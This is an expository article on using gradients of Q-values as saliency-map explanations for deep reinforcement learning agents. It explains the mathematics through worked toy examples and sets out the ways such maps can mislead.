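# Gradients of Q-Values as Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Agents, and How They Mislead

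## Q-values, Q-networks and saliency maps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents estimate a Q-value for each available action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it. If a neural network computes the estimate, anyone who has the network can differentiate its output with respect to the agent's situation to see which parts of the situation the estimate is sensitive to. This takes little computation, but the result is easy to misread. Researchers call it Jacobian saliency, gradient saliency or sensitivity analysis. A plainer name is the explanation gradient, since researchers compute it to explain what an agent's estimate depends on.

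### Reward, value and the Bellman equation

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents on seven Atari 2600 games, including the racing game Enduro, using only the screen image and the score. The *state* is the information the agent uses to choose an action. Here it is the last four frames of the screen, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Several frames are needed because one would not show which way the cars are moving. An *action* is one of the moves the game allows, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The *reward* is the change in score. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so their agents could not distinguish large gains or losses from small ones. A *policy* is the agent's rule for assigning to each state an action, or a probability for each action.

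Points may arrive thousands of steps after the move that earned them, so the agent has to care about more than the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a point earned 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point earned now.

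Three quantities follow, in the notation of Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \pi]$$

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s)}[Q^{\pi}(s,a)]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

The Q-value is the average return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on. The state value V averages the Q-values over the actions the policy would take, and the advantage A measures how much better one action is than that average. Wang and colleagues point out that in Enduro, steering left or right matters only when a collision is close. On an empty road, V may be high while every advantage is near zero.

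The best achievable Q-values, written Q\*, satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here *s′* is the state that follows. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) includes a simple example with a two-by-two grid and a goal beyond the top row. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives a further 10, and γ is 1. For an agent that plays optimally, the Q-value of moving north is −1 + 10 = 9 from the top row and −1 + 9 = 8 from the bottom row. The Q-value of a sideways step along the bottom row is −1 + 8 = 7. In a bottom square, the state value is therefore 8, the advantage of stepping sideways is 7 − 8 = −1, and the *action gap*, the difference between the best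 and second-best Q-values, is 1.

### How a Q-network learns

A table can hold all the Q-values for four squares but not for every screen of Enduro, so Mnih and colleagues used a neural network to estimate Q\*(s,a). Such a network is called a *Q-network*, and theirs is the Deep Q-Network (DQN). It passes the four frames through two layers of image filters and a layer of 256 units, then outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest value, except when it moves at random to explore. The share of random moves fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.

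Training is regression, with one oddity. The program stores each experience as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and keeps the most recent million frames' worth. It then draws 32 records at random, computes a target *y* for each, and adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared error:

$$\big(y-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2,\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^{-})$$

Unlike the fixed labels in ordinary supervised learning, the target *y* depends partly on the network being trained. Only the reward *r* comes from the game, and the rest is the network's own estimate of the next state's value. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. Because the targets change whenever the weights do, later versions compute them with θ⁻, a copy of the weights that is updated only occasionally. Wang and colleagues credit this with making training much more stable. Double DQN addresses another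 problem, which is that the maximum in the formula tends to select overestimates. Many other changes have followed, but according to *SPOTting the Future* (2026) they largely keep the core Q-learning framework.

The error term compares two numbers at one stored state. It does not measure how the Q-value would have changed if the car ahead had been a few pixels further left, which is what a gradient explanation is meant to show. Training therefore fits only the values. Like any differentiable function, the network still has gradients, but they are a by-product of fitting the values. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) describes ordinary training of this kind as learning gradients only implicitly, on the assumption that the true value function is smooth.

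Some research, including work by Debes and Tuytelaars, does add a penalty for wrong slopes, but computing the right slopes requires a differentiable model of the environment. In practice, Debes and Tuytelaars fit slopes with respect to the *action*, which help an agent improve its policy. They also describe a version that fits slopes with respect to the state, which an explanation needs, but they leave it as theory because it requires much more computation.

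(The word "gradient" also turns up inside training itself, which can confuse. Training differentiates the error with respect to the weights. The explanation gradient leaves the weights alone and differentiates the Q-value with respect to the state.)

### Agents with an actor and a critic

Much of the evidence about saliency comes from *actor-critic agents* that have no Q-network. An actor-critic agent has one output that chooses actions, the actor, and another that estimates value, the critic. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) studies a typical design. In a game with *n* actions, the network has *n* + 1 outputs: *n* become the action probabilities, and the last estimates V. Since the network has no Q-values to differentiate, one can differentiate either the actor or the critic instead, and the two maps often look quite different.

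Robotics tends to use another actor-critic variant, in which the action is a continuous quantity such as a torque. The critic estimates Q(s,a) from the state and the action, and the actor learns by moving its action in the direction that raises this estimate. Q therefore has a gradient with respect to the state, but the critic learns from bootstrapped targets like any Q-network, so *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) treats that gradient as a noisy estimate of the true one.

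A Q-network's outputs predict reward and also determine the action, because the agent takes the action with the largest output. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, call this an ambiguity, because each output mixes the value of being in the state with the value of the particular action. A result about an actor's saliency map therefore does not necessarily hold for a Q-value's map, or vice versa.

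### Saliency maps and faithful explanations

When the state is an image, the natural way to display an explanation is a *saliency map*, a heat map laid over the agent's screen that shows how much some output depends on each part. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counted 32 papers that use saliency maps to explain agents, in a literature search that stopped at 2024. Fifteen take the map from an attention mechanism, a module that makes the network weight some image regions above others. Ten perturb the image, and seven use gradients. Four of those seven use Grad-CAM, which differentiates with respect to a layer inside the network instead of the pixels, so at most three of the 32 papers use the explanation gradient in the strict sense.

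*Perturbation saliency* is the main alternative to gradient saliency. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the current frame, run the network again, and record half the squared change in the output, repeating this every five pixels. They chose a blur because a grey square would add a new edge and a new colour, which the network may react to. Perturbation saliency measures the effect of partly removing something from the frame, whereas the explanation gradient measures the effect of a vanishingly small change to one pixel. The researcher again chooses which output to track, so two maps of the same frame can differ because they explain different quantities. Among the perturbation papers, Saulières found some that track the policy and V, some that track Q, and one that tracks the advantage.

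People find these pictures persuasive, which is part of the problem. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes how convincing an explanation is to a person (plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning (faithfulness). The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies just as well to games. A *faithful explanation* describes what the network computes, whether or not it looks sensible. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason for it. A plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

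Researchers cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem, because researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that work on reinforcement learning agents has used saliency maps mainly as exploratory tools. The difficulty of validating faithfulness may be the reason.

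### What a user may be asking

"Why did the agent do that?" can stand for at least three questions:

- What does the agent's value estimate depend on?
- What does its chosen action depend on?
- What in the world causes reward?

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between predictions, behaviour and outcomes in nearly the same way. Their "outcomes" are a little narrower than the question about the world, because they cover only how the agent's own return would change if it lacked some piece of information, whereas a game may also contain sources of reward that the agent has never found. They imagine a self-driving car that follows road signs, each giving a direction and a distance to the destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but the left turn would have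 led there by a route of the same length. The direction on the sign therefore decides the action without affecting the length of the trip. The distance doesn't affect the turn, but one would use it to predict how much driving remains.

In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues computed Shapley values for the toy grid. These credit each feature of the state with the average change in an output when that feature becomes known. Someone who knows neither of the agent's coordinates expects a return of 8.5, the average of 8, 8, 9 and 9. If they learn that the agent is in the bottom row, they expect 8, so the row contributes −0.5 to the Q-value of moving north. But north is the best move from every square, so an agent that couldn't see its row would move in the same way and collect the same reward.

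Tic-tac-toe shows the opposite mismatch. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent and always draws, so every position it meets has a true value of zero, and every square gets a contribution of zero to that value. This includes the two squares holding the marks that the agent must block to avoid losing.

The gradient of a Q-value helps explain the network's value estimate. Explaining the chosen action also requires a comparison between actions. The gradient is even less suited to explaining what earns points in the game, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) uses a causal diagram to show why. The game draws the screen from a hidden record of where everything is, and the network sees only the screen. A saliency method changes the pixels without changing that record, often producing an image the game could never have drawn. The method can therefore show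 how the network reacts to such images, but not what earns points.

### Rewards for the wrong reason

People who have to decide whether to trust an agent have the most practical need for an answer. A high score is not enough to decide this, since an agent can score well by relying on something that will be missing in other environments.

Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained agents to rely on a cue from outside the game. The agents learned to imitate an expert player from frames with "hint pixels" added at the top, which revealed the expert's most likely move. Control agents got random pixels in the same place. Both kinds reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Perturbation maps showed a clear difference. Of 31 students who watched two agents play Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust from video alone,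 and 58.1% did once they also saw the maps. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance which pixels to look for, and the hint pixels were far from anything that matters in the game.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height gives away the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) found that agents trained with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, scored highly and had saliency maps that suggested sensible reasons for their moves. But when the opponent was hidden while still active, the agent failed even to catch the ball. The maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which fits an agent that follows the game properly but could equally come from one that steers by the opponent's paddle.

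The problem also affects games other than Pong and agents other than actor-critic ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of agent, including DQN, on altered, mostly easier versions of 17 Atari games. In one, the cars on a highway stand still while the player's chicken crosses. Every type of agent did markedly worse overall. Human players, tested on 15 of the games, did much better on 11 of them. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents pick the right actions for the wrong reasons. A lower score shows that an agent depended on something in the original game, perhaps only the screen's usual appearance, but does not identify what that was. The tester also has to guess beforehand which change is worth making.

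## How the gradient of a Q-value is computed and what it assumes

The explanation gradient requires no guess about which change to the game is worth testing, because it covers every feature of the state at once. For a state with features $s_1,\dots,s_n$, it is the list of partial derivatives

$$\nabla_s Q(s,a;\theta)=\left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial s_1},\ \dots,\ \frac{\partial Q}{\partial s_n}\right)$$

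at the particular state $s_0$ that needs explaining, with the weights θ and the action *a* held fixed. Each entry is a rate: how fast the estimate rises when one feature increases slightly and the others stay where they are.

### A network with two inputs

Take an invented network that drives a car and is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are the distance to an obstacle, $x_1$, and the fuel in the tank, $x_2$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One hidden unit, $h=\max(0,\ 0.5-x_1)$, becomes active when the obstacle is closer than 0.5. The car can go straight or swerve:

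$$Q(\text{straight})=10x_2-4h,\qquad Q(\text{swerve})=10x_2-h-0.2$$

With the obstacle at 0.4 and the tank at 0.8, *h* is 0.1. The Q-values are 7.6 for going straight and 7.7 for swerving, so the agent swerves. The gradients with respect to distance and fuel are (4, 10) for going straight and (1, 10) for swerving.

Why would anyone read these numbers as importance? Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one input a straight-line approximation fits it well. This is the first-order Taylor expansion, which for a Q-value is

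$$Q(s,a)\approx Q(s_0,a)+\nabla_s Q(s_0,a)\cdot(s-s_0)$$

The gradient serves as the linear model's weights. For the car going straight, the approximation is $7.6+4(x_1-0.4)+10(x_2-0.8)$. With the obstacle at 0.45, it gives 7.8, which matches the network's output. With the obstacle at 0.7, it gives 8.8, but the network outputs 8.0 because *h* switches off between those two positions.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) write out this expansion for Q(s,a) itself in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. They also repeat an interpretation that Simonyan and colleagues had given for classifiers, that the derivative shows which pixels need to change least to affect the output. This interpretation explains how to alter the Q-value, which is not quite the same as explaining what produced it.

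### The backward pass

A network is a chain of simple steps, so the chain rule gives its derivative. In a typical layer, unit *j* computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j$, and applies a function *f*. A small change in input *i* is therefore multiplied by $w_{ji}f'(z_j)$ in the unit's output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the derivative across many layers as a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and slopes. In the car network, distance reaches Q(straight) by a single path, through *h*. The slope into *h* is −1 and the weight out of it is −4, so the derivative is 4. Fuel connects directly to the output with weight 10.

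A real Q-network has far too many paths to list, but software gets the same sum by working backwards. It puts a 1 at the chosen Q-value and a 0 at every other output, then passes this signal down through the layers. Simonyan and colleagues give the rule for each kind of layer in an image network:

- At a layer of image filters, the software convolves the signal with the flipped filters.
- At a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, *z*) as *h* does, the signal passes unchanged if *z* was positive and stops otherwise.
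- At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, the whole signal goes to the position that supplied that value.

What arrives at the input is the gradient.

Q(straight) has no derivative at a distance of exactly 0.5, because its slope is 4 on one side and 0 on the other. The ReLU rule above returns 0 at such a kink. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that gradient methods assume a smoothness that ReLU networks lack. A state rarely lands exactly on a kink, but a deep network has many of them, and the gradient can jump whenever the state crosses one.

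Another way to estimate the gradient, without a backward pass, is to change each input slightly in turn and rerun the network. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the work of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, points out that this takes *n* + 1 runs for *n* inputs and gives only an approximation, because small changes suffer from rounding error and large ones no longer measure the slope at the original input. The DQN of Mnih and colleagues has 28,224 inputs (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), so one gradient would take 28,225 runs. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the backward method takes less than six times as much computation as running the network once, and typically two to three times as much. That figure is for one output, so the gradients of all 18 Q-values in a game with 18 actions take 18 times as much. The backward method also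 uses more memory, since the computer has to store intermediate results from the forward run.

### From image classifiers to Q-networks

The use of gradients as explanations predates deep reinforcement learning. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of a classifier's probability with respect to its input. They wanted to explain single predictions, whereas most tools of the time ranked features for a whole dataset. Some of their classifiers had no gradient, so they fitted a smooth approximation and differentiated that.

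Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a deep network trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. For each pixel, they took the absolute value of the derivative, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image was in colour. To test the maps, they used them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations. Their own network was trained with only class labels, so the maps must carry some information about where objects are. But this is a flawed test of explanations, because a correct map would score badly if the classifier relied on the background.

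Wang and colleagues brought the method to reinforcement learning in 2016, in the published version of their work on dueling networks. A *dueling network* is a Q-network that splits in two after its image filters. One stream outputs a single number, $\hat V(s)$, and the other outputs a number $\hat A(s,a)$ for each action. The network then combines them:

$$Q(s,a)=\hat V(s)+\hat A(s,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'}\hat A(s,a')$$

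To see whether the streams responded to different parts of the Enduro screen, they computed one map for each:

$$\big|\nabla_s \hat V(s)\big|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big|\nabla_s \hat A\big(s,\ \arg\max_{a'}\hat A(s,a')\big)\big|$$

The name "Jacobian saliency" comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of all the derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs.

Neither map is the gradient of a Q-value, and the first is not quite the gradient of the state value either. Averaging the combining formula over all actions cancels the $\hat A$ terms, so $\hat V$ is the plain average of the Q-values, including those of actions the agent would never take. For the car, this average is 7.65, with gradient (2.5, 10), while the state value for an agent that always takes the better action is 7.7, with gradient (1, 10).

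The Q-values constrain the advantage stream even less. Adding the same function of the state to every $\hat A(s,a)$ changes the gradient of $\hat A$ but leaves all the Q-values unchanged, because the formula subtracts the function again. Two networks with identical Q-values can therefore have different advantage maps if one differentiates the stream before the subtraction.

Iyer and colleagues differentiated Q(s,a) itself for a Double DQN agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. A companion paper, *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), contains the same derivation. Both papers use the gradient mainly as a comparison for a method that masks whole objects.

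### Choices that change the map

The formula leaves several decisions to the researcher, and papers differ on all of them.

The output comes first. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, describe the general recipe as $|\partial f/\partial s_i|$, where *f* can come from a Q-value or from an actor's action probabilities. For their own actor-critic agents they combine all the actions into one score:

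$$g_i=\Big|\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial s_i}\Big|$$

This weighted average equals half the derivative of $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2$, which measures how concentrated the policy is on a few actions. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go left or right, and changing one pixel would make left more likely. The probability of left rises as fast as the probability of right falls, so the pixel's score is zero.

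For an actor, one must also choose whether to differentiate the probabilities or the raw scores behind them. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores. They had found, when generating images to typify a class, that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Q-values are already raw outputs, so a Q-network avoids this particular problem.

The sign of the gradient shows whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the estimate. For the car going straight, +4 means that a more distant obstacle raises it. Baehrens and colleagues kept the signs because they show which way to change a feature. Wang and colleagues followed Simonyan's group in dropping them, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still defines a saliency map by the absolute derivative. Ancona and colleagues object that absolute values hide the difference between evidence for an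 output and evidence against it, so they left such maps out of their comparison. Losing the sign matters more for distances and fuel levels than for pixels. A positive sign on a pixel only means that making it brighter would raise the output, and whether a brighter pixel shows more of the ball depends on the background.

Atari agents usually see several frames at once, so the gradient contains a separate map for each frame. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, normally show only the map for the last frame. They warn that signed maps would cancel if averaged over the frames. For example, a network that detects movement by subtracting one frame from the next has equal and opposite derivatives for the same pixel in the two frames. Showing only the last frame's map avoids this cancellation but leaves out how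 the earlier frames affect the Q-value.

The brightness scale of a gradient map also matters, because rescaling each frame to its own maximum makes a faint gradient look as strong as a large one. Rosynski and colleagues compared per-frame scaling with a single scale for the whole video, using guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals at each ReLU on the way back. The maps flashed from frame to frame when each frame was scaled separately. With a single scale, they changed more smoothly, and viewers could recognise states with weak gradients.

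Finally, one can explain a single state or average over many. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, class gradient saliency as a local method, meaning that it explains one decision in one situation. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of industrial compressed-air systems, instead scores each feature *j* by averaging over *N* sampled states:

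$$G_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s^{(i)})}{\partial s_j}\right|$$

The function here is the policy, so the score describes the agent's actions rather than its value estimates. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents cancellation, which can otherwise be severe. When Baehrens and colleagues explained why certain irises were not *versicolor*, the reason was smaller petals for one species and larger petals for another. The average still depends on which states are included. If an obstacle is close in one state out of ten, the car's average score for distance when going straight is 0.4, although the slope is 4 whenever an obstacle is near.

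### Units, and variants that cancel them

Suppose an engineer changes the car's fuel gauge to report percent, so the input is 80 instead of 0.8, and changes the fuel weight from 10 to 0.1 to match. The network computes the same Q-values and the agent takes the same actions. But the gradients are now (4, 0.1) for going straight and (1, 0.1) for swerving, so fuel, which used to rank above distance for both actions, now ranks below it.

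Differences in scale between inputs are less of a problem for Atari, where all pixels share one brightness scale, than for a controller whose inputs mix pressures, temperatures and forecasts. Dividing each feature by its typical spread makes the features comparable, but requires deciding what spread is typical.

Another remedy is to multiply each derivative by the feature's current value. For the car going straight, this gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for distance and 8 for fuel, whether fuel is measured as a fraction or a percentage. Ancona and colleagues argue that this product measures something different from the gradient. In their example, capital after ten years is $1.05x_1+10x_2$ for two investments of \$100,000 and \$1,000. The second investment has the larger derivative, so the next dollar should go there. But the first contributes \$105,000 of the final sum and the second \$10,000. They call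 the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one, and they think people who want an explanation usually want the global kind.

A global attribution needs a *baseline*, a state that counts as having nothing in it. Multiplying by the input implicitly uses zero. *Integrated gradients*, a more careful version, averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline $\bar s$ to the actual state, then multiplies by the distance travelled in each feature:

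$$R_i=(s_i-\bar s_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial Q}{\partial s_i}\big(\bar s+\alpha(s-\bar s),\,a\big)\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then add up exactly to the difference in Q between the two states. For the car, however, the baseline decides even the sign:

| Measure for going straight | Distance | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, fuel as a fraction | 4 | 10 |
| Gradient, fuel in percent | 4 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 1.6 | 8 |
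| Integrated gradients, from an obstacle at 0 and an empty tank | 1.6 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, from an obstacle at 1 and an empty tank | −0.4 | 8 |

Having the obstacle at 0.4 is better than a collision but worse than an open road. Both numbers are correct, and a user who sees only one needs to know which comparison it comes from.

Raw gradient maps tend to look noisy, so other variants try to make them clearer. *Sparks of Explainability* lists several, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added.

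### What the plain gradient has in its favour

The plain gradient requires neither a baseline nor a mask. The perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues depend on the width of the blur, the size of the patch and the spacing between patches. Such settings can affect a map considerably. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the map was concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Iyer and colleagues paint over whole objects, so they need a detector to find the objects and have to choose a background colour.

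It is also cheap. On an 80 by 80 screen, a blur every five pixels means running the network on 256 altered frames, against one backward pass. Xing and colleagues found gradient maps quicker to produce than perturbation maps for an actor-critic agent, which matters for a system that has to explain itself in real time, though the gradient maps were noisier. (The backward pass does require access to the network's weights. Perturbation works on any model that one can run.)

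Greydanus and colleagues prefer perturbation but grant that gradients are efficient and have a clear mathematical meaning. They note that their own measure approximates a gradient in one direction, the direction of the blur. The full gradient covers every direction, so it predicts the effect of any perturbation, as long as the change is small enough. For example, if the car moves 0.05 closer to the obstacle and burns 0.02 of its fuel, the predicted change in Q(straight) is 4 × (−0.05) + 10 × (−0.02) = −0.4, and the network's output does fall from 7.6 to 7.2.

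### Five assumptions

The gradient correctly describes how the network's output responds to tiny changes in its input. People usually want to draw further conclusions from it, and each of these requires an assumption.

1. **The learned slope matches the true one.** This matters to anyone who wants to learn about actual reward and not just about the network. Since training fits only the values, a network can estimate returns well and still have the wrong gradient.

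2. **Small changes tell us about large ones.** *Deep Learning for Physicists* slips from one to the other when it suggests estimating the derivative by removing a cat's whiskers, which is not a small change to a picture of a cat. If the car's obstacle is at 0.6, the derivative for distance is zero, although moving the obstacle to 0.4 would lower Q(straight) by 0.4. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) treats such flat regions as a basic defect of gradients.

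3. **Features can vary separately.** A partial derivative changes one input and freezes the rest. A car that drives towards an obstacle also burns fuel, and a ball that moves across a screen changes dozens of pixels together. Greydanus and colleagues warn that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images altogether. One can combine the entries for a realistic change, as in the calculation above, but a saliency map shows them one pixel at a time.

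4. **Units are comparable.** Ranking features by their derivatives treats a change of one unit in each as equally large. The fuel gauge shows how arbitrary that can be.

5. **Sensitivity of value means importance for the action.** *Explain Your Move* (2019) points out that a feature can change the Q-values of all actions and still be irrelevant to which one the agent picks. Fuel has the largest entry in both of the car's original gradients, but it adds the same 8 points to going straight as to swerving. With the obstacle at 0.4, the agent would swerve on a full tank or an empty one.

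## Why sensitivity of value need not matter to the choice of action

Even if the network's Q-values were exactly right, fuel would dominate the car's gradients and have no effect on its steering. A Q-value combines the value of the state with the value of the action, and only the value of the action can favour one action over another.

### Value and advantage have separate gradients

Since the advantage is Q minus V, the gradient of a Q-value splits in the same way:

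$$\nabla_s Q(s,a)=\nabla_s V(s)+\nabla_s A(s,a)$$

The first term is the same for every action. A feature that raises V by 5 without changing the advantages raises every Q-value by 5, so the best action stays the same. Wang and colleagues note that their dueling network needs only its advantage stream to choose an action.

Take a *greedy* agent, one that always picks the action with the highest Q-value. With the obstacle at 0.4 and the tank at 0.8, the car's gradients with respect to distance and fuel split like this:

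| Action | Gradient of Q | Gradient of V | Gradient of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | (4, 10) | (1, 10) | (3, 0) |
| Swerve | (1, 10) | (1, 10) | (0, 0) |

All of fuel's slope comes from V. However, the advantage of a greedy agent's preferred action is zero by definition, so differentiating it gives only the zeros in the bottom row, which are uninformative.

The action gap, the Q-value of swerving minus that of going straight, avoids this problem. It equals 3*h* − 0.2, so its gradient is (−3, 0) and it does not depend on fuel. The gap is 0.1 and shrinks by 3 per unit of distance, so the two actions would be equally good if the obstacle were 0.033 further away.

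Actions can share almost all of their Q-value. Wang and colleagues trained a Double DQN agent on Seaquest, a submarine game, and found an average action gap of about 0.04 and an average state value, V, of about 15. They were worried about noise, since a small error can reorder actions whose values are so close. These figures compare the sizes of values, not their slopes, so they don't show that the gradient is also almost entirely about V. A state value near 15 has a small gradient if it hardly varies from screen to screen, and a gap of 0.04 may change sharply when one pixel does.

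### Identical behaviour, different gradients

A result about training rewards shows how loosely a Q-value's gradient is tied to behaviour. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) examines when a designer can add rewards to guide an agent without changing which policy is best. Designers can easily get this wrong. Klassen's 2016 lecture on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

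The safe kind of bonus comes from a *potential*, a number Φ(s) for each state. The agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from *s* to *s′*. Without discounting, a full circle earns nothing, because the agent pays back on the return leg whatever it gained on the way out. To see what this does to the Q-values, subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^{*}(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

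The right-hand side adds γΦ(s′) and takes it away again inside the maximum, which is allowed because Φ(s′) does not depend on *a′*. The result is the Bellman equation for the new rewards, with Q\* − Φ in the place of Q\*. Writing Q′ for the Q-values under the new rewards,

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s),\qquad \nabla_s Q'(s,a)=\nabla_s Q(s,a)-\nabla_s\Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the optimal policy is unchanged. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, not just the best one. (If γ is 1, Φ must be zero in the state where the task ends.)

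For the car, let Φ be $10x_2$. The bonus then penalizes the agent for the fuel it burns. A fuller tank still leads to more reward later, but it also leads to larger penalties, and the two cancel. The new Q-values are −4*h* for going straight and −*h* − 0.2 for swerving, with gradients (4, 0) and (1, 0). Neither depends on fuel, yet the car swerves in the same situations as before. With Φ = $-90x_2$, both Q-values would have a slope of 100 for fuel.

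By choosing a smooth Φ, a designer can give the gradient of a single Q-value any size and direction without changing the agent's behaviour. Only the differences between the actions' gradients stay the same. Setting Φ equal to the optimal V turns the Q-values into advantages. Klassen mentions this choice for a different reason: it would make the task easy to learn.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) extended the result to agents that are still learning. One learner receives the bonus, while the other starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ instead. Given the same experience, both make the same updates, so their Q-values differ by Φ throughout training. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) points out that the proofs assume agents choose actions by relative differences in value, as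 a greedy agent does.

The agent with the bonus faces different rewards from the agent without it, so its gradient should be different, and each gradient accurately describes its own agent's expected reward. But the two agents behave identically, so the differences between their gradients cannot help explain that behaviour.

### The same problem in classifiers

An image classifier computes a score $f_i$ for each class, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i=e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function *g* of the image to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇*g* to every score's gradient.

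*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered version of VGG19, a standard image classifier. Heat maps computed from the altered network's raw scores kept highlighting the upper left corner of a picture, while maps computed from its probabilities stayed as they were. (These maps used gradients at the last layer of image filters instead of at the pixels.)

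The algebra is the same as for potentials, but nothing in a classifier's training determines *g*, because the training error depends only on the probabilities. A Q-network, by contrast, has to predict actual returns, and adding 5 to all its outputs would make those predictions wrong. Srinivas and Fleuret call the gradient of a single raw score meaningless on its own. The gradient of a Q-value is meaningful, but it concerns expected reward and not the choice of action. An actor that feeds its raw scores through softmax is in the same position as the classifier.

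Ordinary classifiers nevertheless tend to produce sensible-looking maps from raw scores. In tests on image classifiers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods located the relevant region better with raw scores than with probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. The gradient maps became more structured when they trained networks to improve that model, and less structured when they made it worse. If they are right, a map may highlight a bird because the network has learned what birds look like, and not show how the network tells one species from another.

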